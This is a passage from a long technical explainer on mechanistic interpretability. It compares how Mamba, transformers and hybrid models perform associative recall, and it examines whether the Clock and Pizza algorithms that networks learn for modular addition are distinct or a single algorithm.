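In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, which makes the task easy for a convolution. Natural language is less regular. A model reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" has to connect "chicken" with "John", even if more words separate them. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, associative treecall, in which the distance between related tokens varies. They generated strings from a random grammar in which each "parent" symbol produces several "children", and asked the model for the parent of a given child.

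Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on treecall at every width, and the mechanisms were broadly the same as before. But this time Mamba could also learn the task without its convolution, reaching 93.4% at width 256, slightly more than Based at 92.2%. In this version, restoring the *value* position recovered most of the performance, so removing one small component had changed what each layer does and switched Mamba to two-layer induction, like a transformer.

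Accuracy on treecall can partly reflect memorisation, because some parent-child pairs are more common than others. A one-layer attention model, which fails at ordinary associative recall, got 75% on treecall. When the team held back a fifth of the possible pairs from training, the widest attention model scored 96% on familiar pairs and 68% on new ones. But the interventions gave largely the same results on both, so the evidence about mechanisms doesn't depend on memorised pairs.

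It is less clear how much Mamba needs the convolution for ordinary associative recall. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained models more than 3,000 times and found that Mamba scores near zero at most learning rates but almost perfectly at a few, which a coarse search can easily miss. A well-tuned Mamba still performed well when they removed the convolution. Adding a convolution to a one-layer transformer let it solve the task, much as smeared keys had done for Olsson and colleagues.

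Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested this using tiny one-layer models with 1,024 numbers in the state and 32 pairs to remember. With the same training settings for all models, adding a convolution raised the accuracy of a gated version of DeltaNet from 52% to 98%, and that of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, from 15% to 59%. After they tuned the learning rate, the DeltaNet variant reached 87% without a convolution, so most of its apparent need for one had come from poor tuning. Mamba-2 without a convolution never got above 17%. This doesn't refute Okpekpe and Orvieto, because the researchers wrote their own version of Mamba-2, which trains less well than the official one. It does show that whether a model needs a convolution can depend on how it updates its state.

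Okpekpe and Orvieto also looked for the sudden improvement during training that accompanies induction heads in transformers. Recurrent models mostly improved smoothly. The researchers take this as a sign that these models don't form induction heads, but the shape of a training curve is weak evidence about mechanisms. A one-layer transformer in the same experiments had a sudden drop in loss and still failed the task.

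### How much a fixed state can hold

A model with a fixed-size state can remember only so much, however well it is trained. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this for copying a random string. A state of M bits can take at most 2^M different values, so if there are more possible strings than that, some of them must lead to the same state, and the model can't tell them apart. The limit can still be fairly high. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each contains 32,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for roughly 2,000 tokens.

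In practice, SSMs do worse than this. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mambas with about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 characters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples. When the team trained models on strings of up to 50 characters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more slowly. Pretrained Pythia transformers were also much better than Mambas of similar size at finding a number in a phone book in the prompt, even though the Mambas were better at predicting ordinary text.

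The simplest circuit that Koren and colleagues describe gives each token in the vocabulary its own row and column in the state, like a full lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would need 2.5 billion entries. A trained Mamba compresses the table by mapping each token to a much shorter vector, chosen so that any two vectors are nearly at right angles. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, which also uses a short code in place of the full key. Because the angles aren't exact, when the model looks up "C", the product of key and query is slightly above or below 0 for the other keys, and their values add noise to the answer.

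To test this account, they trained a simplified Mamba, without gates or nonlinearities, on the task. Its state looked random, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary with the model's own weights recovered the table of keys and values. In an ablation, the simplified layer recalled nearly perfectly with a two-token convolution and failed completely without one.

The noise leads to a formula for the probability of a correct answer when there is a single query:

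probability ≈ Φ(√(N × D / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here D is the model's width, N is the number of state entries for each unit of width, F is the number of pairs, and V is the vocabulary size. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first square root measures how far the right answer stands out from the noise, and the second measures how high the noise is likely to reach among V candidate tokens.

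With N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, the formula predicts 97% accuracy for 16 pairs, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64. Doubling the vocabulary instead reduces the 97% only to 96%. To maintain accuracy, the size of the state, N × D, therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The researchers also proved that no model with a fixed-size state can do fundamentally better.

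The formula matched the simplified models closely. Full Mambas did somewhat better than the simplified ones and followed a curve of the same shape once one constant was fitted. These results are for the best of several seeds, because the aim was to measure how much a state can hold, not how reliably training finds the solution. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion weights, recall also declined as the number of pairs grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

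SSMs can also fail when their memory isn't full. Boesch and Wee took models that could recall 32 pairs and trained them on sequences with only four pairs, followed by a long stretch of distracting tokens. Accuracy fell to chance even for the shortest sequences. They then kept the architecture the same but varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, and 7 of 10 seeds learned the task, compared with 1 of 10 without this variation. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, raised a pretrained Mamba's accuracy at finding a fact in a long text from 84% to 92% by amplifying some activations in one layer. This didn't enlarge the state, so the state must have already held information that the model was failing to use.

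### Gather and aggregate heads in larger models

Evidence from larger models suggests that pretrained transformers and SSMs share another two-step mechanism. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies how models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. To answer, a model has to identify the right option and find its letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, a "gather" head collects the contents of each option at the option's last token. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and picks out the right one.

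SSMs don't have attention patterns, but we can calculate something similar from their update equations. These determine how much each earlier input contributes to the current output, which gives a weight for every pair of positions. Bick and colleagues used these weights to find gather and aggregate heads in two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B.

To test whether the heads matter, they first removed the later layers of each model that weren't needed for MMLU. Removing either the gather head or the aggregate head from the shortened Llama then reduced its MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the level of guessing, but didn't change its score on tests of general knowledge. In all three models, forcing the remaining heads to follow the proposed pattern exactly did not reduce accuracy, which is good evidence that the pattern is sufficient. The full Llama can partly compensate for losing a head.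 On a dictionary of 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 86% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

The SSMs did the same thing less precisely. Their aggregate heads also picked up tokens next to the summaries, and the models needed more of these heads. The shortened Llama kept 98% of its score with one head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

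Llamba's gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's. This is weak evidence for universality, because Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama. Falcon-Mamba is more informative because it was not trained to imitate a transformer. Its heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, also near the middle.

Bick and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict the finding of direct retrieval in SSMs, and attribute this to the difference between small models trained on synthetic tasks and pretrained language models. The two findings mostly agree, though, because Mamba's direct retrieval also has two steps, joining and then retrieving. The remaining difference is that the steps happen in one layer in the small models and in two in the large ones. This may be partly because an answer option can easily be longer than the four tokens that Mamba's convolution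 covers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) is more cautious about the comparison with transformers. In several pretrained SSMs, removing the 5 to 10% of channels that contributed most to copying weakened recall more than removing random channels did. The study calls these channels "functionally analogous" to induction heads but doesn't claim they are equivalent.

Hybrid models combine SSM layers with a few attention layers, and those studied so far rely on the attention layers for retrieval. When Bick and colleagues blocked nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B from aggregating, the model's MMLU score fell from 64% to 35%, while its general knowledge was unaffected. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid made from a small Llama by keeping 20 attention heads and converting the other 492 into SSM heads. Eleven of the 20 were critical for retrieval, compared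 with five of the 492. This division was partly built in, because the developers had kept the 20 heads that mattered most for retrieval in the original model.

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports that removing attention from two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 reduced retrieval to 0%. The SSM layers did not compensate, even though Mamba and Falcon-Mamba retrieve information without any attention. The SSM layers in the hybrids probably never learned to retrieve because attention did it throughout training.

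## What are the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition?

Modular addition works like a clock face. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. With a modulus of p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and sums that reach p start again from 0. Whether Mamba and transformers share an algorithm for recall depends on how detailed the description is, but for modular addition, researchers can write the candidate algorithms as formulas and check which one fits a network better. By 2023 they had two candidates, the Clock and the Pizza, from similar networks that had learned the same task.

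### Why researchers study modular addition

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI to complete tables of operations such as a + b modulo 97. Each number was a bare symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network saw part of the table during training and then filled in the rest. At first it only memorised the examples it had seen. On division modulo 97, it got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it took almost a million steps to do as well on the others. The team named this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), they discovered it because a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

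Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, compare modular addition to the fruit fly because the networks are small enough for researchers to train thousands of them and examine every weight. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) still describes modular addition as the most commonly studied function in research on grokking. The task is also useful for comparing algorithms because researchers can test every possible input. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs, so they can confirm that two networks always give the same answers.

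### Numbers on a circle

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circle. On a circle with frequency k, each number t has the angle

angle of t = 360° × k × t / p

and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point. For p = 12 and k = 1, this is an ordinary clock face with neighbouring numbers 30° apart and 0 at an angle of 0°. For k = 5, neighbours are 150° apart, and the numbers wrap around the circle five times. A network can use several circles at once, because each one takes up only two dimensions of the vector for each number. If we write w for 360° × k / p, the angle of t is simply wt.

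### The Clock

Adding the angles of a and b gives w(a + b), which is the angle of the answer. Sums above 360° cause no trouble, because a full turn leads back to the same point. But the network has cosines and sines, not angles, and adding those doesn't add the angles. It has to multiply them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

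The network then compares the resulting point with the point of each candidate answer c:

logit for c = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The comparison is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input and can be ordinary weights. The earlier step is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

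For 8 + 6 modulo 12 at frequency 1, the angles are 240° and 180°, and the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The two formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°. The angles add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, and 2 is at 60° on the clock. The logit is 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8 on the opposite side.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the Clock algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. They called it Fourier multiplication, and the name "Clock" came later. Attention does some of the multiplication, because a head multiplies each value it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the values varied as waves of the same frequency, so their products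 had the form the Clock requires. Most MLP neurons also closely fitted products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five terms from the logits considerably increased the loss, while removing everything except those terms reduced it by 70%.

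A network needs several frequencies because one cosine barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full period of 113. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is far below the right answer's when the network adds the two scores. An answer that is off by 16 still scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but it scores well below zero at frequency 52.

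Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks trained from four other random seeds. Each network used only three or four frequencies, which differed between networks: one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. This pattern fits the weak form of universality. Pretrained language models may also use a version of the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes this for three mid-sized models.

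### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm, which doesn't multiply the inputs at all. It starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points. By a standard identity, the average is:

x = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

y = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

This point lies inside the circle. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on how far apart a and b are. Its angle is half the summed angle, w(a + b)/2, plus 180° if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative.

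The MLP then doubles the angle, which turns half the sum into the full sum. This also removes the uncertainty about direction, because opposite directions differ by 180°, which doubles to a full turn. For example, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both equal 2 modulo 12. Their averages lie on opposite sides of the circle, at 30° and 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

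The last step is the same as in the Clock, but the length of the average remains as a factor:

logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by this factor rather than by exactly how the MLP doubles the angle, because any network that simply adds the two points starts with a vector whose length depends on a − b.

For 8 + 6, the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43). This point lies at 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2. The logit for 2 is now 0.87 instead of 1, and the logits for 1 and 3 are 0.75.

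An MLP can double an angle because its neurons are nonlinear. These networks usually use ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, so two of them can together compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so a few absolute values are enough to approximately double an angle. Their simplest version puts 8 + 6 at about 63° instead of 60°, which is still much closer to 2 than to 3.

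Trained networks use many more neurons and do this more accurately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron responds most strongly when the average points in a particular direction, and then raises the logits of answers near *twice* that angle. The neurons' directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum of their contributions approximates an integral, as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. This integral is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The pattern held in another 150 transformers.

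When Pearce and colleagues supplied the circle in advance, a network with only five neurons learned to add perfectly modulo 67. They also proved that if the neurons square their inputs, the doubling is exact and the length appears squared in the logit.

### When the two points cancel

The Pizza fails when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. For 9 + 3 modulo 12, the points lie at 270° and 90°. Their average is the centre of the circle, which has length zero, so every answer gets a logit of zero. The points for 8 and 2 also average to the centre, so the MLP cannot distinguish 8 + 2, which is 10, from 9 + 3, which is 0. The Clock avoids this because it adds the angles, and 270° + 90° is a full turn, which gives 0.

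Using other frequencies doesn't help with 9 + 3. The points cancel at every odd frequency, and 0 and 6 share a point at every even frequency, so they get the same logit. The networks in these studies use odd moduli, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Modulo 59 at frequency 3, the average of the points for two numbers that are 10 apart has a length of only 0.03. At frequency 17 its length is 0.93, so a network that adds up the logits from both frequencies can still find the answer. The Pizza algorithm therefore uses several frequencies both to separate the right answer from similar ones, as the Clock does, and to handle pairs that nearly cancel at one frequency.

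### Constant and learnable attention

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on 80% of the 3,481 sums modulo 59 and kept only the runs that got all the remaining sums right. They began with two one-layer models. In Model A, every attention head gave both numbers the same fixed weight, so attention could only add their vectors. Model B had ordinary, learnable attention.

Both models placed the numbers on circles. To test which algorithm Model A ran, the researchers kept only one circle in its number vectors and compared its logits with the two formulas. For each of its three main circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the length factor predicts. Model B's accuracy didn't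 depend on the difference.

The team then defined two measures that can classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, uses gradients, which describe how a logit would change if the numbers in a vector changed slightly. For a given a, b and c, the researchers computed the gradients of c's logit with respect to the vector for a and the vector for b. They measured how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged this over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The gradients are equal in the Pizza, because only the sum of the two vectors matters, but generally differ in the Clock, because the effect of changing either input depends on the other.

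The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the logits of the correct answers:

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread among all pairs

"Spread" means the standard deviation. If the difference between a and b fully determines the correct logit, as it does in a pure Pizza, the measure is 0. A value near 1 means the difference has almost no influence.

| | Model A | Model B |
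|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | learnable |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

Model A's architecture nearly guarantees symmetric gradients, so a high gradient symmetry score can rule out the Clock but can't show that a network runs the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza. It is typically below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock.

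### Several copies in one network

Model A ran three copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, one on each main circle, and added up their logits. Each copy compensated for some of the others' errors. Each main circle also had a companion circle with twice the frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of the main circle nearly coincide on the companion, so their average has almost full length where the main circle fails. This average points away from the answer, and the network reversed its sign. For 9 + 3 modulo 12, both numbers would be at 180° on a circle with frequency 2, and reversing their average would give 0°, the right answer.

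Removing the companions from the finished model reduced its accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early in training to compensate for the Pizza's weak spots and then shrink because of weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes weights towards zero. Yip and colleagues give the companions a larger role. They noticed that the logits of supposed Pizza networks are closer to the Clock's than the formula predicts, and they attribute this to circles with twice the main frequencies.

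### The switch between algorithms

To find out when training produces each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × learnable attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

At an attention rate (α) of 0, the network is like Model A, and at 1 it is like Model B. The team trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates, first at a width of 128 numbers per vector and then at widths from 32 to 512.

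At width 128, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the algorithms was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width. The researchers attribute this to the MLP becoming more capable as the network widens, while each attention weight remains a single number. Widening would therefore favour the Pizza, which relies on the MLP. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

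The trend extends beyond the range they first studied. After several tries at width 1,024 with fully learnable attention, they obtained a network that met their definition of the Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.16 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. So networks with ordinary attention can learn the Clock but don't always do so, and the need for several tries suggests that chance also plays a part. Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores, and the team suggests that these may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

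How the two numbers enter the network also matters. Among networks without attention, those that added the two vectors before the MLP had much lower distance irrelevance than one-layer networks that placed the vectors side by side. The side-by-side networks were also less likely to form circles. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also placed the inputs side by side and varied the learning rule in MLPs that learned addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm rather than the Pizza algorithm.

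### Networks without circles

The plots of attention rate and width include only networks whose number vectors formed nearly perfect circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or on looping three-dimensional curves. The filter was strict, so it may also have excluded some slightly imperfect Clocks and Pizzas. But Ziming Liu, one of the study's lead researchers, told Quanta Magazine that only about 40% of the algorithms the team found were varieties of the two, and that they hadn't deciphered the rest. The sharp boundary therefore applies only to the networks that researchers understand, which are a minority even on this simple task.

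Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's set-up or starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms, even when the training data stays the same. The evidence is strongest for changes in architecture, because they systematically varied only the attention rate and the width. The conclusion also depends on counting the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms. Liu counts them separately because, although both place the numbers on a circle, they then use the sines and cosines differently. McCracken and colleagues and *On the geometry and topology of representations* later argued that the two are one algorithm.

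## Are the Clock and the Pizza two algorithms or one?

McCracken and colleagues made the first case for a single algorithm in May 2025. They argued that Clock and Pizza networks both find the answer by combining partial information about remainders. In December, much of the same team made a second case in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, based on the shapes that the networks' activations form.

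### Remainders and cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us break a sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5, because 15 = 3 × 5:

1. Modulo 3, both numbers leave 2, and 2 + 2 leaves 1. The answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13.
2. Modulo 5, the numbers leave 3 and 1, and 3 + 1 = 4. The answer must be 4, 9 or 14.
3. Only 4 is on both lists, and 8 + 11 = 19 is indeed 4 modulo 15.

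Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a smaller modulus. The theorem guarantees that the lists have exactly one number in common if the smaller moduli share no factor and multiply to the full modulus.

Some of the circles that networks learn correspond to cosets. Modulo 66, a circle with frequency 11 has only six positions, 60° apart, and the multiples of 6 from 0 to 60 all share one position. A neuron that responds to one of these numbers responds equally to all eleven.

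But most studies use prime moduli such as 59 or 113, which have no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition. Modulo 67, frequency 11 gives every number its own position, but 0, 6, 12 and 18 are spaced only about 5.4° apart. An *approximate coset* is a run of numbers in neighbouring positions, like these. A neuron that responds most to 0 responds almost as strongly to 6 and 61, and a little less to 12 and 55.

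The proposed algorithm, the "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem", uses several frequencies. For each one, neurons identify approximate cosets that contain the answer. Numbers belong to these cosets to varying degrees, so the network adds up each number's scores across the cosets and outputs the number with the highest total, rather than ruling numbers out.

Networks with composite moduli often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, alongside others that don't, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The team had first expected these networks to learn the exact theorem.

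### From single neurons to the answer

McCracken and colleagues describe a neuron in the first MLP layer with two formulas, where w again stands for 360° × frequency / modulus:

input to neuron = cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

effect on logit of c = positive part of input × cos(w(c − s − t))

The neuron responds most strongly when a = s and b = t, and it then raises the logits of s + t and nearby numbers on the circle. On a clock face, a neuron with s = 8 and t = 6 raises the logit of 2 the most. It also responds at half strength to 8 + 9, where it still raises the logit of 2 the most even though the answer is 5. The network gets the right answer because it has many neurons with different values of s and t, and their errors largely cancel.

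In Pizza networks, s and t are equal, which produces the angle-doubling that Yip and colleagues describe as numerical integration. The integral that the neurons approximate is:

∫ ReLU(cos(h − φ)) × cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here h is half the summed angle, φ is a neuron's preferred angle, and the integral covers a full turn.

Just five evenly spaced neurons give nearly the right direction. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the average points to 210°. The neurons with preferred angles of 0° and 72° output zero. Those at 144°, 216° and 288° respond with strengths of 0.41, 0.99 and 0.21, and they push the output towards twice their preferred angles, which are 288°, 72° and 216°. Adding these three pushes as arrows gives a direction of about 59°, close to the 60° of the right answer, 2.

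In the 512-neuron network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. They also derived an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, without running every input. This limit was much looser, at 48 to 70%, but below the 100% at which the explanation would be uninformative. They also trained 151 networks from different seeds, and in 100 of them, every neuron's input frequency matched its output frequency. In those 100 networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

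Other researchers have found much the same arrangement. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks that add the two inputs. They also found that the output angle is twice the input angle, and they describe the cancellation of errors as majority voting. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports the more general rule that the output angle is the sum of the two input angles. But its input weights were close to square waves, which switch between two values, instead of smooth cosines. The shared description therefore fits the steps better than the exact shape of the weights.

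### How many frequencies are enough?

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer's score beats every other score by more than δ × m, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. The right answer scores m, so δ is the lead as a share of that score. For a lead of 10% with 90% probability, the formula requires 5 frequencies modulo 59 and only 9 modulo 5,900.

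In trained MLPs and transformers, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve for both prime and composite moduli. This confirms the theorem but is weak evidence that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. The theorem assumes only that each frequency contributes cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, regardless of how the network computes this term, so a pure Clock would need just as many frequencies.

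Some networks use far more or far fewer frequencies. One-layer MLPs that have a separate input for each number, instead of a learned vector, use every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding either a second layer or learned vectors reduces this to a handful, and the team doesn't know why. A few networks used just one frequency, though only under training settings at the edge of the range the team tried. These networks solve the task without combining information from different circles, so networks don't have to use the proposed algorithm, though they usually do.

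### Tests on deeper networks

To test their neuron formula, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under a wide range of settings. They then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves and checked whether the networks still worked. In MLPs, waves in a and b alone were enough to keep 100% accuracy in every layer. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer. Later layers also needed waves in a + b, which the Clock produces when it multiplies its inputs.

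The team also renumbered the inputs so that every neuron had a frequency of 1, after which neurons from an MLP, a Pizza network and a Clock network looked alike. The comparison is fair because addition doesn't depend on how the numbers are labelled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) shows that there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers modulo 113 that preserve every sum. Two networks with different frequencies can therefore be relabelled versions of each other.

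All the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets when the modulus was 66. This preference is better evidence for the remainder account than the logarithmic growth is, because neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula obviously explains it.

### A disc or a torus

The December study looks at all the neurons with the same frequency together. If each neuron has s = t, their inputs depend on only two numbers:

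cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's average. Over all pairs of a and b, they fill a disc. If s and t vary independently, the inputs depend on four numbers: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and one for b.

The disc is a projection of the torus, and the projection loses information. Pairs that cancel are separate on the torus but all end up at the centre of the disc, which is why the Pizza fails on them.

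The researchers compared four architectures on addition modulo 59: a transformer with constant attention (Pizza), a transformer with learnable attention (Clock), an MLP that adds the vectors for the two numbers, and an MLP that receives them side by side. For the transformers, they analysed networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the Pizza network, the Clock network and the adding MLP, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. The side-by-side MLP needed four, with about 25% each, as expected for a torus. In the Clock network, the neurons' combined activity was also strongest when a and b were close, although a dependence on a − b was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

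The team then trained 703 networks of each kind, 2,812 in total. (One sentence in the study can be read as 703 in total, but two appendices say 703 per architecture.) For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. When s = t, this pair has a = b. In both transformers, the pairs for most neurons were on or near the diagonal a = b, while in the side-by-side MLP they were spread widely.

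The next table gives the distances between architectures for this test and for the two 2023 measures. A distance of 0 means two distributions are identical. Distances can be compared only within a column.

| Architectures compared | Neurons' preferred pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learnable attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and adding MLP | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
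| Learnable attention and adding MLP | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Learnable attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Adding MLP and side-by-side MLP | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two transformers are the most similar pair on every measure, but they still differ clearly in gradient symmetricity. The study calls this difference very strong, although some individual networks overlap.

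The transformers' resemblance to the adding MLP is less certain. When the team measured how far each neuron's centre of activity was from the diagonal, the transformers were closer to the side-by-side MLP (0.70 and 0.64) than to the adding MLP (0.77 and 0.75). The team concludes in an appendix that the transformers are far from vector addition, but in the main text calls all three architectures nearly the same. The adding MLP's neurons are exactly on the diagonal, so even a small spread produces a large distance, which may partly explain why the transformers measured farther from it.

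For deeper networks, the team used Betti numbers, which count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each. The two transformers and the adding MLP mostly had discs in the first layer, then discs or circles in later ones. The side-by-side MLP went directly from a torus to a circle. The method also classified some logits as discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole in the middle.

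### Does the Clock occur in practice?

The December study concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". It counts a network as a Clock only if attention places each pair on the circle at the angle of a + b before the MLP acts. Its theorem rules this out only by assuming that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, a sum that lacks the products needed to compute that angle. The conclusion therefore depends on how well this formula fits trained networks.

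It fits most first-layer neurons well. In transformers with learnable attention, some neurons also contain a wave in a + b, so attention does part of the multiplication. In the Clock that Nanda and colleagues originally described, attention and the MLP could share the multiplication. The new results are good evidence against a Clock in which attention does all the multiplication, but weaker evidence against this shared version.

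Because of their companion circles, Pizza networks can also have logits that fit the Clock's formula better than the Pizza's. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%. The companions add a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

which favours the right answer when the two points on the main circle cancel and works against it when they coincide. This evens out the strength of the signal across pairs, so the logits depend less on a − b.

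*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter summary of work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reaches a more moderate conclusion. Both transformers have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. On this view, the two formulas describe different stages of one computation.

### A discovery or a choice of description?

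The unification is partly an empirical discovery. Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's neurons as products of waves, and first-layer neurons could have fit that description instead of being mostly sums. The unification also gives researchers something specific to look for in the next network they study.

Approximate cosets are closer to a choice of description. The definition sets no upper limit on their width, so any neuron that follows a cosine has one automatically. A cosine is positive on about half of the circle, so a neuron's approximate coset modulo 67 can include 33 numbers. The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose. The exact theorem needs few remainders because a number has few factors, while a network needs few frequencies because randomly chosen waves rarely give high values to the same wrong answer.

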